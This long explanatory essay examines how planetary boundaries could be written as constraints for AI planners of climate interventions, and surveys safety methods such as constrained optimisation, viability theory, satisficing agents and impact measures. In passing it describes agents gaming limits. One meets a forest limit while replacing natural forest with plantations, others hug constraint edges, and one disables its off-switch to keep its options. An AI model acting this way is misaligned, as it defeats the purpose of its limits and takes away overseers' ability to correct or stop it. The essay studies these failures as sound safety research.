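The climate variables describe SAI better. In the example, the balanced programme moves radiative forcing from deep in the high-risk zone to just inside the safe operating space. Carbon dioxide stays at 426 ppm and aragonite saturation at 2.85, both outside their boundaries. If people kept burning fossil fuels, both would get worse while the forcing stayed safe. A planner that had to meet every limit could not present SAI as a complete solution.

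This protection disappears if somebody shortens the list to one variable for each process and keeps forcing as the one for climate change. A planner could then meet the climate limit without removing any carbon dioxide. Forcing may still seem the natural choice because it includes other greenhouse gases and particles as well as carbon dioxide.

A net forcing of 1.0 watt per square metre can also describe both a planet with small human influences on its energy balance and one with 3.1 watts of warming influence and 2.1 watts of cooling from particles. The second planet is exposed to termination shock. A specification should therefore require the planner to report the forcing with and without the intervention, and should limit the difference, because it indicates how large the shock could be.

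### Why biomass crops do badly

The planetary boundaries framework is most useful for assessing biomass crops, which researchers have tested against it. *Collateral transgression of planetary boundaries due to climate engineering by terrestrial carbon dioxide removal* (Vera Heck and colleagues, 2016) used a simple carbon cycle model and found that removing carbon with plants could push the world past the land boundary. *Biomass-based negative emissions difficult to reconcile with planetary boundaries* (Heck and colleagues, 2018) used detailed simulations of plantations and found that large ones would take the world closer to the freshwater boundary and further past those for land, biosphere integrity and nutrient flows.

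The title of a 2025 study by Johanna Braun and colleagues gives its conclusion: *Multiple planetary boundaries preclude biomass crops for carbon capture and storage outside of agricultural areas*.

A rough calculation shows why so little room remains. *Climate and ecological constraints of cultivating bioenergy crops for climate mitigation* reports that scenarios for limiting warming to 2°C use about 8 billion tonnes of dry biomass a year by 2100, with a range of 2.5 to 14 billion. About half of that weight is carbon. Richardson's team puts the yearly growth of land plants in the Holocene at 55.9 billion tonnes of carbon, so the share taken by the crops would be

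$$\frac{8 \times 0.5}{55.9} \approx 7\%.$$

The HANPP boundary is 10% for all human uses, including food, timber and grazing. People already take 21%, and new plantations on wild land would raise that to about 28%. Putting the plantations on existing farmland would avoid most of the increase, but the food grown there would have to come from somewhere else.

Land is just as limited. At an assumed yield of 10 tonnes per hectare, growing 8 billion tonnes of biomass takes 8 million square kilometres, nearly the area of Brazil.

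Irrigation could reduce the area needed but would use more water. *Increased precipitation over land* cites estimates from 34 scenarios that biomass crops would need between 125 and 11,350 cubic kilometres of irrigation water a year. People now consume about 1,700 cubic kilometres of river and groundwater a year, and the highest estimate is nearly three times the framework's old limit of 4,000. In *Irrigation of biomass plantations may globally increase water stress*, Stenzel, Greve and colleagues (2021) concluded that irrigated plantations could increase water stress by more than climate change would. The crops also appear to increase rainfall over land, which may relieve some of this stress.

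The plantations might not remove much carbon. *Land-use emissions play a critical role in land-based mitigation* found that the extra land conversion needed for a 1.5°C target could make the land lose carbon overall, especially where crops replace carbon-rich ecosystems. In such places, protecting or restoring forest could remove more carbon than the plantations would. The carbon dioxide variable would reflect that failure, but only after the land had been cleared.

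These results depend on applying several boundaries at once. A planner with only a water limit would use more land, and vice versa. With both limits, plus those on nitrogen and plant growth, it cannot solve one problem by making another worse. The framework can prevent these trade-offs for biomass crops because it has a variable for nearly every resource they use.

### Harms with no control variable

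Nothing comparable exists for the sea. Mathesius, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) confirm in *The ocean* that acidification is the framework's only explicit ocean boundary. Their team, which includes Rockström, is reviewing several possible additions.

The most developed proposal is to add the loss of oxygen from water to the planetary boundaries. Kevin Rose and colleagues proposed it in *Aquatic deoxygenation as a planetary boundary and key regulator of Earth system stability* (2024). In a discussion recorded in *Integrating the ocean into the Planetary Boundaries framework* (Meng and Fan, 2026), the marine scientist Ariel Pezner said that the ocean had lost nearly 3% of its oxygen since the 1970s. The deeper parts of lakes and reservoirs have lost as much as 18.6% of their oxygen since 1980. Water without oxygen can also release nitrous oxide and methane, so the loss may add to warming.

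Mathesius and colleagues judge each candidate by three tests. The process must help keep the Earth system stable, disturbing it must be able to cause large or irreversible change, and scientists must be able to measure it reliably over time. Oxygen loss seems to pass the first two. The third is harder because, according to Pezner, oxygen records are scarce along coasts and nobody knows the lowest safe level for many tropical species.

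The choice of control variable could also decide which interventions pass. Mathesius and colleagues list two candidates, the concentration of dissolved oxygen and the volume of water with very little oxygen. In the model study of Southern Ocean iron fertilisation described earlier, oxygen fell in the Southern Ocean while the most oxygen-poor waters of the tropics shrank. The first measure could therefore get worse while the second improved. If the framework adopted only the second, iron fertilisation might gain another "improved" in the table. A specification should use both measures for each ocean basin separately.

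Sam Dupont, an acidification expert who took part in the same discussion, doubts that any single number can work. He considers the framework more a communication tool than a scientific one, and thinks thresholds make sense only locally, where researchers can account for exposure and sensitivity. He said that after 20 years of research, scientists still struggle to set thresholds even in well-studied places. This is a good argument against relying on a global oxygen limit alone, but a weaker one for having no limit, because then nothing would lead the planner to account for oxygen at all.

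A boundary for oxygen in water would still not protect the oxygen in the air, which Russell's catalyst consumed. Living things use up almost all the oxygen produced on land and at sea, so the amount in the air barely changes on timescales that concern people. Nobody studying present human pressures would make protecting it a priority. Anyone writing limits for an AI therefore has to consider what a new technology could alter, as well as what people are altering now.

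The framework has no variable for stratospheric temperature either. Radiative forcing describes the energy balance of the whole planet, so it would show the cooling from SAI but not the heating of the layer that holds the particles.

The deep sea is another large omission. HANPP currently covers only plants on land. Richardson's team explains that people mostly take fish and other animals from the sea, which changes how energy moves through the food web more than it reduces the total. Ellycia Harrould-Kolieb, another participant in the discussion, would like a boundary for "ocean integrity". She also mentioned an almost ten-year-old proposal to extend the land boundary to the seafloor, which the framework has not adopted. *The ocean within planetary boundaries* (Dai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds that existing variables do not capture ocean circulation well enough.

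### Global averages and slow readings

A global average can be within its safe limit while large regions exceed theirs. In Mongabay India's *Justice takes centrestage in latest Earth Commission report* (2023), Bala said that the world was within the global aerosol boundary, but that nearly 85% of people lived where fine particles exceeded the local limit, an average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. *Planetary Health Check* (Pullepu and Aggarwal, 2026) reports that the global measure, the difference in aerosol optical depth (AOD) between the hemispheres, has since improved, falling from 0.076 in 2023 to 0.063 in 2025, though parts of Asia and Africa were still over the regional AOD limit.

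Rockström and colleagues calculate that 15 micrograms corresponds to an AOD of about 0.17. That conversion should not be used for SAI, because people do not breathe the air 20 km up. An AOD limit meant to protect their lungs would block some stratospheric programmes for the wrong reason. A health limit should stay in micrograms, measured at ground level.

An engineer who copied only the global limit for ozone would miss large regional losses. A strong SAI programme might reduce average ozone by 1–2%, which would leave it within its boundary, but even a much smaller programme could remove about 60 Dobson units over Antarctica in spring. Richardson's team says that scientists should assess the 5% limit "by latitude", and on that basis the far south already exceeds it for three months of the year.

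An annual average can mislead in the same way. In 2023 the AOD difference averaged 0.076 over the year but was about 0.1 in the northern spring and summer, when dust storms are common and the Indian monsoon begins.

Other variables respond too slowly to guide a running programme. A species counts as extinct only when its last member has died, so a project could destroy most of a seabed community without changing the extinction rate for decades. Data on marine species are also sparse, which Mathesius and colleagues say skews the measure towards life on land. Richardson's team concedes that the extinction rate is hard to use in practice and hopes that direct measures of genetic diversity will replace it. Until then, an AI that adjusts an ocean programme would need limits on a variable that responds faster, such as the abundance of a few sensitive species near the site.

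The concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is easy to measure, but a single project hardly affects it. Removing a billion tonnes lowers the concentration by about 0.13 ppm at most. An alkalinity programme that removed a billion tonnes a year would need about eight years to lower it by 1 ppm, and emissions from elsewhere would hide the change. The operators could not tell from the global figure whether their programme worked, so they would have to measure the carbon taken up at each site.

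### Meeting a limit without protecting anything

An AI that searches for the easiest way to satisfy a limit may find one that defeats the limit's purpose. Richardson's team, for example, used satellite maps of land cover to estimate how much forest remains. If such a map counts a plantation of a single fast-growing tree species as forest, an AI could replace natural forest with biomass plantations and report no loss. The constraint would have to specify natural forest, and somebody would have to check that the map doesn't count plantations as natural forest.

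The limit on novel entities has a similar weakness, partly because its definition changed. The 2015 version included "naturally occurring elements mobilized by anthropogenic activities", but the 2023 version covers only things that would not exist without people, such as synthetic chemicals, plastics and genetically modified organisms. Sulphate, iron and olivine all occur in nature. Iron added to the ocean and nickel released from ground olivine might have counted under the 2015 wording, but a planner can now release millions of tonnes of either without affecting the variable.

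That rule could even lead a planner to choose the worse material. Suppose it must choose between a synthetic particle that still needs years of safety tests and a natural mineral that nobody has tested in the stratosphere. The limit forbids the first until the tests are complete but does not apply to the second. For an intervention on this scale, the testing requirement should cover every substance released, whatever its origin, and include effects on the air and sea as well as on living things. Richardson's team acknowledges that few safety studies consider effects on the Earth system.

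## Writing limits as constraints when most are already exceeded

A list of limits has no effect on an AI system until someone writes it as rules the system must follow. Several people have proposed doing this with the planetary boundaries. Their proposals mostly concern AI's overall effect on the environment rather than climate interventions, but any rule of this kind has to deal with the fact that humanity has already exceeded most of the boundaries.

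### Proposals to bind AI by the boundaries

The proposal with the most standing is "Earth alignment", which *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence* (Gaffney, Carrero-Martinez and colleagues, 2025) offers as a guide for developing and deploying AI. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability* lists its three criteria. AI should speed up the shift to a sustainable economy in ways that stay within the boundaries "or at least do not obstruct them". It should give people fair access to tools for sustainability without concentrating power, and it should support social trust and reliable information. The researchers also want governments to label AI systems that clearly threaten the Earth's stability as "high" or "unacceptable" risk. Their three-page article in *Nature Sustainability* is a non-binding recommendation, and its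 criteria are far too general for a machine to apply.

*Earth Is the Training Distribution*, an essay by Pharand-Deschênes on Globaïa's website, calls for stricter rules, with planetary boundaries "installed as inviolable conditions", just as a constitution stops a majority from overriding basic rights. His detailed suggestions, though, concern the energy and water that computing uses.

*Constraining the Technosphere* (Rogers, 2026) describes Biosphere Sentinel, a design in which an AI refuses requests that break ecological rules. One component would translate each answer from prose into formal statements, which a logic program would check. Rogers says the accuracy of the translation still needs testing, and he leaves evidence that the design works to a later paper. The paper is a single-author preprint that follows his blog post *An Ecological Constitution for Artificial Intelligence*, which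 names three chatbots as his collaborators.

### The empty feasible set

The standard way to add limits to a reinforcement learning problem is the constrained Markov decision process. It keeps the states, actions and reward of the ordinary version and adds a cost function $C_i$ and a budget $d_i$ for each limit. The agent looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t C_i(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d_i \;\text{ for every } i.$$

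This form limits a running total, while a planetary boundary limits a level. To write a boundary in this form, a designer can set the cost at 1 for each year when carbon dioxide is above 350 parts per million (ppm) and at 0 for every other year. The total is then the number of years in breach, and a budget of zero means the limit must always hold.

Any larger budget needs care, because the discount factor applies to costs as well as rewards. With a discount factor of 0.97 a year, a permanent breach that begins in a hundred years counts as only $0.97^{100}/0.03 \approx 1.6$ years of breach. A budget of two years, intended to forgive a brief accident, would therefore also allow the agent to break the limit permanently after a hundred years. Constraints on lasting harm should use undiscounted totals over a stated period.

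A budget of zero leaves no feasible plan. Seven of the nine boundaries are already exceeded, so every plan, including doing nothing, violates the constraints in its first year.

No plan could fix this quickly. Carbon dioxide is at 426 ppm, and lowering it by 1 ppm means removing about 7.8 billion tonnes. If a programme removed 5 billion tonnes a year, the return to 350 ppm would take

$$\frac{(426-350)\times 7.8}{5} \approx 119 \text{ years}.$$

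Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that all other net emissions have stopped and ignores outgassing, the release of carbon dioxide from the sea and land as the concentration in the air falls. At today's emissions of roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, the same programme would not stop the concentration from rising.

Moving the limits out to the high-risk lines does not help much. Carbon dioxide would be within its limit of 450 ppm, but radiative forcing, nitrogen, phosphorus and the human share of plant growth would all still exceed theirs.

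If no plan can meet every limit, planning software may simply report that no solution exists. Some learning methods instead keep raising the penalty for exceeding a limit for as long as the breach lasts. If no plan can end the breach, the penalty grows until the original goal hardly counts. The agent would then favour whatever reduced the breach fastest, even if that damaged things nobody had listed.

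### Five repairs and how they fail

When a limit is impossible to meet, designers can relax it in several ways. The rules below apply five of these methods to carbon dioxide, with illustrative numbers.

| Repair | Rule for carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| No worsening | The plan may not raise the concentration |
| Deadline for return | The concentration must be at or below 350 ppm by 2100 |
| Ranked limits | Compare plans on carbon dioxide first, and on other limits only if they tie |
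| Share per actor | Each project must remove its share of the excess 593 billion tonnes |
| Limit on probability | The chance of ever exceeding 450 ppm may be at most 1% |

A ban on worsening comes close to the phrase "at least do not obstruct them" in the Earth alignment criteria. It has to apply only to the difference the plan makes compared with a world without it, because other people's emissions will keep raising the carbon dioxide concentration whatever the plan does. The ban can also block useful work that begins with some harm. For example, quarries and ships for an alkalinity programme emit carbon dioxide before the sea has absorbed any. A small allowance would let such a programme start, but allowances add up, and 0.1% a year becomes about 10% in a century. The ban also accepts all the damage already done, so it would allow a plan that kept carbon dioxide at 426 ppm for ever.

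A deadline forces improvement but doesn't limit what happens before it. Soldatenko and Yusupov (2017), in *On the Application of Optimal Control Theory to Climate Engineering*, used a very simple climate model to find the stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) plan that needed the least effort, measured by the square of the sunlight reflected. Under very high emissions, they required the temperature in 2100 to equal that of 2020 and set no limit in between. The optimal plan let the planet warm by 2.8°C by 2085 and then cooled it rapidly in the last fifteen years. Such a temporary overshoot could push an ice sheet past its threshold.

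When Soldatenko and Yusupov also capped the aerosol at about 19 million tonnes, the plan could no longer meet the deadline and ended about 1.2°C too warm. Each limit was reasonable, but no plan could meet both. A ceiling that falls every year is safer than a single deadline. For the removal programme above, the ceiling would fall by 0.64 ppm a year.

Ranking the limits settles conflicts between them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does something similar for an AI assistant, with weights large enough that telling the truth always outweighs a low-impact score and the task reward combined. The proof requires known bounds on the lower-ranked scores, and nobody has an agreed bound for environmental damage. Strict ranking also gives absurd results when the top item can always improve a little. A planner that ranked carbon dioxide first would accept any amount of damage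 to rivers to lower it by another 0.01 ppm. Treating plans within, say, 1 ppm of each other as tied would prevent the worst of this, but somebody would still have to choose the order. The planetary boundaries framework does not rank its two core boundaries, climate and biosphere integrity, against each other.

Giving each actor a share of a limit sets a target that a single project can meet. Pharand-Deschênes suggests tying computing to a share of the remaining carbon budget, which he puts at 110 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for a 67% chance of staying within 1.5°C. Measured against the 350 ppm boundary, no budget remains, and each share becomes an amount of carbon dioxide to remove. Split equally among 8.2 billion people, the excess is about 72 tonnes each. Splitting it by past emissions or by wealth would give very different shares. Even if every AI removed its share, the planet could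 stay outside the boundary because others had not removed theirs.

A cap on the probability of exceeding a limit works only if the limit has not already been exceeded, so it is useless for the 350 ppm limit on atmospheric carbon dioxide. The cap must cover the whole period rather than each year separately, because a 1% risk every year becomes a 63% risk over a century if the years are independent. The probability also has to come from a model, which will assign zero probability to any hazard it omits.

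These rules fail in different ways, so it seems sensible to combine them. Ordinary constraints could still apply to ozone and other variables that remain inside their boundaries. For variables already outside, the countries or programmes that control the total could face a limit that tightens over time, while each project would have to avoid adding to the breach. For irreversible changes, the rules could limit the probability of their occurring over a century or more. Nobody appears to have tested a combination like this.

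### Staying within limits over time

A constraint on the present state can be satisfied even when harm is already unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time. Changes in the climate take decades, so a specification needs to account for which futures are still reachable.

In the 1990s, researchers in Potsdam developed an approach called "tolerable windows". People first agree on guardrails, such as a maximum temperature and a maximum cost, and the researchers then work out all the paths that stay within them. A government can choose among those paths instead of accepting a single optimum.

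Viability theory supplies the mathematics. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, use two of its ideas. The viability kernel of a set of acceptable states $Y$ is

$$\text{Viab}(Y) = \{\,y_0 \in Y : \text{some policy starting at } y_0 \text{ stays in } Y \text{ for ever}\,\}.$$

The capture basin of a target is the set of states from which some policy can reach the target. The speeding car is in $Y$ but outside the kernel.

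To estimate the kernel, a computer lays a grid over the acceptable states and deletes every point from which all available actions lead off the grid. It then deletes any points that now lead only to deleted ones, and repeats this step until there are no more to delete. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 grid points per variable, three variables need a million points, and the framework's fourteen variables would need $10^{28}$.

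Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, use these ideas to sort states by how safe they are. They picture humanity in a boat. Sunny water stands for acceptable states, dark water for unacceptable ones, the current for what happens by default, and rowing for deliberate management.

| Region | Within the limits now? | How the world can stay within them | Can it reach a shelter? |
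|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Yes | No management needed | Already there |
| Glade | Yes | Manage until it reaches a shelter | Yes, without breaking a limit |
| Lake | Yes | Manage for ever | Yes, but only by breaking a limit for a time |
| Backwater | Yes | Manage for ever | No |
| Dark upstream | No | It must first get back inside | Yes |

Heitzig and colleagues place today's Earth in the "dark" because it is outside core planetary boundaries, and they assume it can still reach a "shelter". Cutting emissions and restoring ecosystems would move it towards one. Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would instead move it to a "glade" or a "lake", where interrupting the injections could cause very rapid warming.

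An ordinary constraint set treats a shelter and a backwater as equally good, since both are within the limits. This is a serious omission when people must keep up the intervention. The specification should also require that a path stays open to a state that needs no intervention.

The ban on worsening has another weakness in states called lakes, where people must choose between managing the system forever and temporarily breaching a limit to reach lasting safety. The ban rules out the breach, so it always requires permanent management. That may be right when the breach would kill people, but people should make the choice knowingly.

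*Conceptualizing World-Earth System resilience* (Anderies, Barfuss and colleagues, 2022) defines resilience as the share of all accessible paths that lead to a safe and just state. This measure can be used even when limits are already exceeded. A rule that no plan may reduce this share would still leave at least one permitted option, because doing nothing can satisfy it. However, the share depends on which paths the modellers count, and the paper's model has only two regions and five variables.

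### A learning agent in two model worlds

*Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues, 2019) tested the approach with a learning agent. Its simpler model, which Kittel's team built, has three variables: excess carbon in the air, economic output, and accumulated knowledge of renewable energy. The agent had to keep excess carbon below 345 billion tonnes and yearly output above $40 trillion, roughly its level in 2000.

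The carbon limit corresponds to 450 ppm, the high-risk line. Kittel and colleagues put the current excess at 240 billion tonnes, based on 400 ppm, so the starting state was inside the limits. If the carbon limit had been set at 350 ppm, the starting state would have been outside it, and the experiment would have begun with an empty feasible set. By the same conversion, today's excess is about 295 billion tonnes, which uses up about half of the gap between the model's starting state and its carbon limit.

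At each step the agent could halve basic economic growth, support renewables through taxes and subsidies, do both, or neither. It used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the total future reward of each action and learns from stored experience. Training ran for up to 10,000 episodes, and an episode ended early if the agent crossed a limit. The researchers tried two rewards. One gave a point for every step within the limits, and the other grew with the distance from the limits.

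The agent stayed within the limits by following paths that Kittel's team had used their grid method to rule out. Early on, it had to both slow growth and support renewables. Later, it had to let growth recover to keep output from falling below the minimum.

The choice of reward affected the outcome more than the limits did. Agents rewarded for distance from the limits always headed for the shelter, a world run on renewables where management could stop. Some agents rewarded only for staying within the limits met every constraint but produced an outcome few people would have chosen. They settled in a backwater, where they kept a fossil-fuel economy just within the limits by switching policies on and off forever and could no longer reach the shelter.

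A second model with seven variables was harder for the agent. At first it did nothing between years 20 and 60, which looked harmless but broke the carbon limit after year 100. With more training it learned to act early. Then its success rate fell again, probably because its memory had filled with later years and lost the examples of early decisions that mattered most. Errors in the measurements it received could also sharply reduce its performance.

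This approach is encouraging for exploring models, but it is far from ready for running an intervention. Both simulated worlds have a single decision-maker, and neither includes SAI or ocean fertilisation. The agent learned by repeatedly crossing the limits, which nobody can allow on the real planet. The disagreement with the grid method is also worrying, because if two methods differ over a model with three variables, neither can yet be used to certify a plan for the Earth.

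### Plans that run along the edge

The backwater agents stayed close to the limits because nothing in their reward encouraged them to keep away. Soldatenko and Yusupov found the same pattern by exact calculation. After seeing the 2.8°C detour, they added a ceiling of 0.5°C or 1°C on warming at every moment. The optimal plan let the temperature rise to the ceiling, held it there, and lowered it only in time to meet the 2100 target, because any earlier cooling would have taken effort without being rewarded.

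With the 1°C ceiling, the plan released about 1 million tonnes of sulphur a year on average but 5.6 million in 2100, the last year that counted. People in 2101 would inherit the programme at its largest, when a sudden stop would be most dangerous. A specification should therefore limit the state of the world at the end of a plan.

Forecasts have errors, so a plan that aims exactly at a limit will break it half the time if the real outcome is equally likely to be above or below the forecast. If the errors are normally distributed, aiming 1.64 standard deviations inside the limit reduces this to 5%. The true figure will be higher if the plan was chosen from many candidates, because the plan that scores best is often one whose harms the model has underestimated.

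With many limits, the planner may reach several at once. If it has ten quantities to set and every effect is proportional to them, there is normally a best plan that sits exactly at ten of the limits. Scientists who set each limit separately may never have considered that combination.

### Limits that are safe only one at a time

*Human impacts on planetary boundaries amplified by Earth system interactions* (Lade, Steffen, de Vries et al., 2020) surveys how the nine processes affect one another and provisionally estimates the strength of each link. It finds a dense network in which most links amplify human impacts and so shrink the safe operating space. Global Agriculture's *Interactions between planetary boundaries amplify human impact on Earth* reports that the interactions have almost doubled the direct impacts, and that climate and biosphere integrity account for more than half of the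 network's combined strength.

An invented example shows what this does to a list of limits. Two processes each have a safe level of 1. People put pressure $p$ on one and $q$ on the other, and each process passes on 0.3 of its own level:

$$x = p + 0.3y, \qquad y = q + 0.3x.$$

A pressure of 0.9 on either process alone is safe. If both pressures are 0.9, each level rises to 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and exceeds its limit. The first process stays safe only if $p \le 0.91 - 0.3q$, so the right limit on one pressure depends on the other. Heitzig and colleagues expect the boundaries of the truly safe regions to have this conditional form, while the published planetary boundaries are mostly simple thresholds.

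Limits on measured levels would catch this kind of interaction, though perhaps only after years of delay. They would miss cases in which one kind of damage lowers the threshold for another. For example, a partly cleared forest may die back at a lower temperature than an intact one. The specification needs a joint limit for such pairs, or a much larger margin on both individual limits.

The links between boundaries can also help. Rockström, a co-author, said in the Potsdam Institute's press release that reducing pressure on one boundary will in many cases reduce it on others. According to the same release, global calculations of this sort do not translate directly into policy, because how to stay within the boundaries varies from place to place. SAI may not bring the same benefits as cutting emissions, since it leaves the carbon dioxide in the air.

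### Agents that do not maximise

Much of this trouble comes from asking an agent to maximize its score. A satisficer instead accepts the first action that is good enough, and a quantilizer picks at random from the top few per cent of actions. Jobst Heitzig, who led the work on shelters and lakes, has since helped to design a third kind of agent, described in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024). This agent is given an aspiration, which is a range of acceptable results on several measures at once. For SAI, the aspiration might be 0.4–0.6°C of cooling with an ozone loss of at most 1 Dobson unit. Cooling by 0.7°C would then be a failure, so the agent has no reason to exceed the range.

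The agent first uses a model to work out which results it can reach from each state. It then picks a candidate action fairly freely, perhaps one that avoids side effects. If that action would take the expected result outside the acceptable range, the agent chooses randomly between it and other actions that bring the expected result back into range. After each step, it updates its aspiration to one it can still meet. Dima and colleagues prove that the expected result stays within the range if the original aspiration was feasible and the model is right. The same method can cap the probability of each bad event.

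A limit on the expected result is a weak guarantee when there is only one planet. A plan with equal chances of no cooling and 1°C of cooling has an expected cooling of 0.5°C, in the middle of the acceptable range, although neither outcome is acceptable. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the spread of results small, but for a planetary-scale intervention, a limit on the spread should probably be compulsory.

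*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rejects satisficers and quantilizers as general safety measures because they would reduce performance too much. That objection is weaker for planetary-scale interventions. A company might not buy a chatbot that settles for adequate answers, but it would be worth paying somewhat more than the optimum for a cooling programme that stays well away from its limits.

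Giving up maximisation does not solve the problem of impossible limits, however. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows that a satisficing learner never stops exploring when its target is too high. If such a learner ran a real programme to reach 350 ppm within a decade, exploring would mean trying one new intervention after another on the planet itself.

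## Impact measures for harms nobody listed

A highly capable AI might find a way to cool the planet that no climate scientist has considered, and nobody would have written limits for its side effects. Impact measures could help limit those effects because they do not require a list of harms.

### Low impact without a list

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, argue that a list of prohibitions has to grow with an AI's power. A weak AI that people ask to cure someone's cancer will look for drugs. A powerful one could also succeed by killing the patient, which destroys the cancer cells too. Designers can forbid that, but the more an AI can influence, the more they have to forbid. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest keeping the goal simple and adding a cost for changing the world:

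$$U = u - \mu R.$$

Here $u$ is the score for the goal, $R$ is the impact, and $\mu$ is the weight on $R$. The score is capped but the impact is not, so that a huge success cannot outweigh a huge impact.

Defining $R$ is difficult because anything an AI does will at least move some atoms. Their main proposal describes the world with millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI estimates how likely each combination of values is if it is on ($X$) and if nobody ever switched it on ($\neg X$). The impact is the largest difference between the two probabilities:

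$$R = \max_w \left|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\right|,$$

where $V_w$ is the combination of values in world $w$. Nobody has to know which variables matter. There only have to be so many that an AI could not remake the world without disturbing some of them.

### Three ways to score lost options

Later measures focus on the options that a change destroys. Moving a box by one square permanently removes options if the box gets stuck in a corner, but not if it stays in the middle of the room.

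Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, begin with the states of the world that an agent could still bring about. For every pair of states $x$ and $y$, the agent estimates how easily it could get from one to the other:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right].$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes. If the discount factor $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90, and one that the agent can never reach scores 0. The agent then compares its present state $s_t$ with the baseline $s'_t$, the state the world would otherwise be in. For each state it works out how much reachability it has lost, ignores any gains, and averages over all $|S|$ states:

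$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s} \max\left(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\right).$$

The agent's reward falls by $\beta$ times this average. A simpler method penalizes the agent only if it can no longer return to its starting state. The penalty is the same for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one, because either makes a full return impossible. The relative reachability penalty grows with the number of states lost.

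Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, replaces states with goals. Designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which are extra reward functions $R_i$ that it should stay able to pursue. For each one the agent learns $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$, the total reward it could collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. It compares this with the no-op $\varnothing$, the action that counts as doing nothing:

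$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $R'$ is the reward the agent receives, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the penalty. The division turns the penalty into a fraction of what the agent could achieve after doing nothing.

The auxiliary goals can even be random. Breaking an expensive machine makes it harder to do almost anything in a factory, so an impact measure can detect the damage even if its goals have little to do with the machine. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) treats the problem as a game in which people reveal what they want only after the AI has started to act. Climate intervention has the same structure, since nobody knows what people in 2100 will want from the ozone layer or the sea.

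AUP counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that expects people to switch it off can preserve its options by disabling the switch, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalise this.

The future-tasks method starts from the reason why side effects matter, which is that people may want something else from the same environment later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the agent a bonus for staying able to do other tasks:

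$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s).$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, and $V_i^*(s)$ is higher the sooner the agent could finish it. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ at each earlier step. With this bonus alone, an agent might take food away from people so that it could still do future tasks involving the food. The full method therefore gives credit for a task only to the extent that it would also have been achievable by default. In a deterministic environment, this means replacing $V_i^*(s)$ with the smaller of $V_i^*(s)$ and $V_i^*(s')$, where $s'$ is the baseline state. In that case, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

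### A worked example

Suppose a planner can choose stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), ocean iron fertilisation or no intervention. The designers pick three auxiliary goals and score each from 0 to 1 by how soon people could achieve it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Do nothing | SAI | Iron fertilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for cooling | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Restore the ozone layer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
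| Rebuild tropical fisheries | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Restore Arctic sea ice | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Total loss on the three goals | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total change on the three goals | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If each goal stands for one state, relative reachability gives both interventions an average loss of $0.3/3 = 0.1$. The future-tasks bonus also falls by 0.1 in both cases, from 0.53 to 0.43. SAI cools more, so it scores higher than iron at any weight.

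AUP divides the total change by 1.6, the sum of the scores for doing nothing. SAI then scores $1 - 0.44\lambda$ and iron scores $0.6 - 0.19\lambda$. The planner picks SAI if $\lambda$ is below 1.6, iron if $\lambda$ is between 1.6 and 3.2, and nothing if $\lambda$ is higher. SAI does worse under AUP only because it helps the sea ice, which is one of the reasons for cooling the planet.

The choice of goals matters as much as the formula. Suppose the designers add a fourth goal, ending the intervention safely, on which doing nothing scores 1.0, iron 0.9 and SAI 0.5. The average losses become 0.2 for SAI and 0.1 for iron. Relative reachability then favours iron when $\beta$ is above 4.

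### Tests in small worlds

The first tests used gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms made of squares. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The quickest route pushes the box permanently into a corner, and a slightly longer one pushes it aside. Either push made an exact return to the starting state impossible, so agents that tried only to keep that state reachable took the quickest route. Agents with relative reachability or a version of AUP took the longer one.

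In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues made the puzzle harder by adding coins to collect and more boxes to push. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode.

| Extra reward | One box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact calculation | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
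| Future tasks, neural network estimate | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

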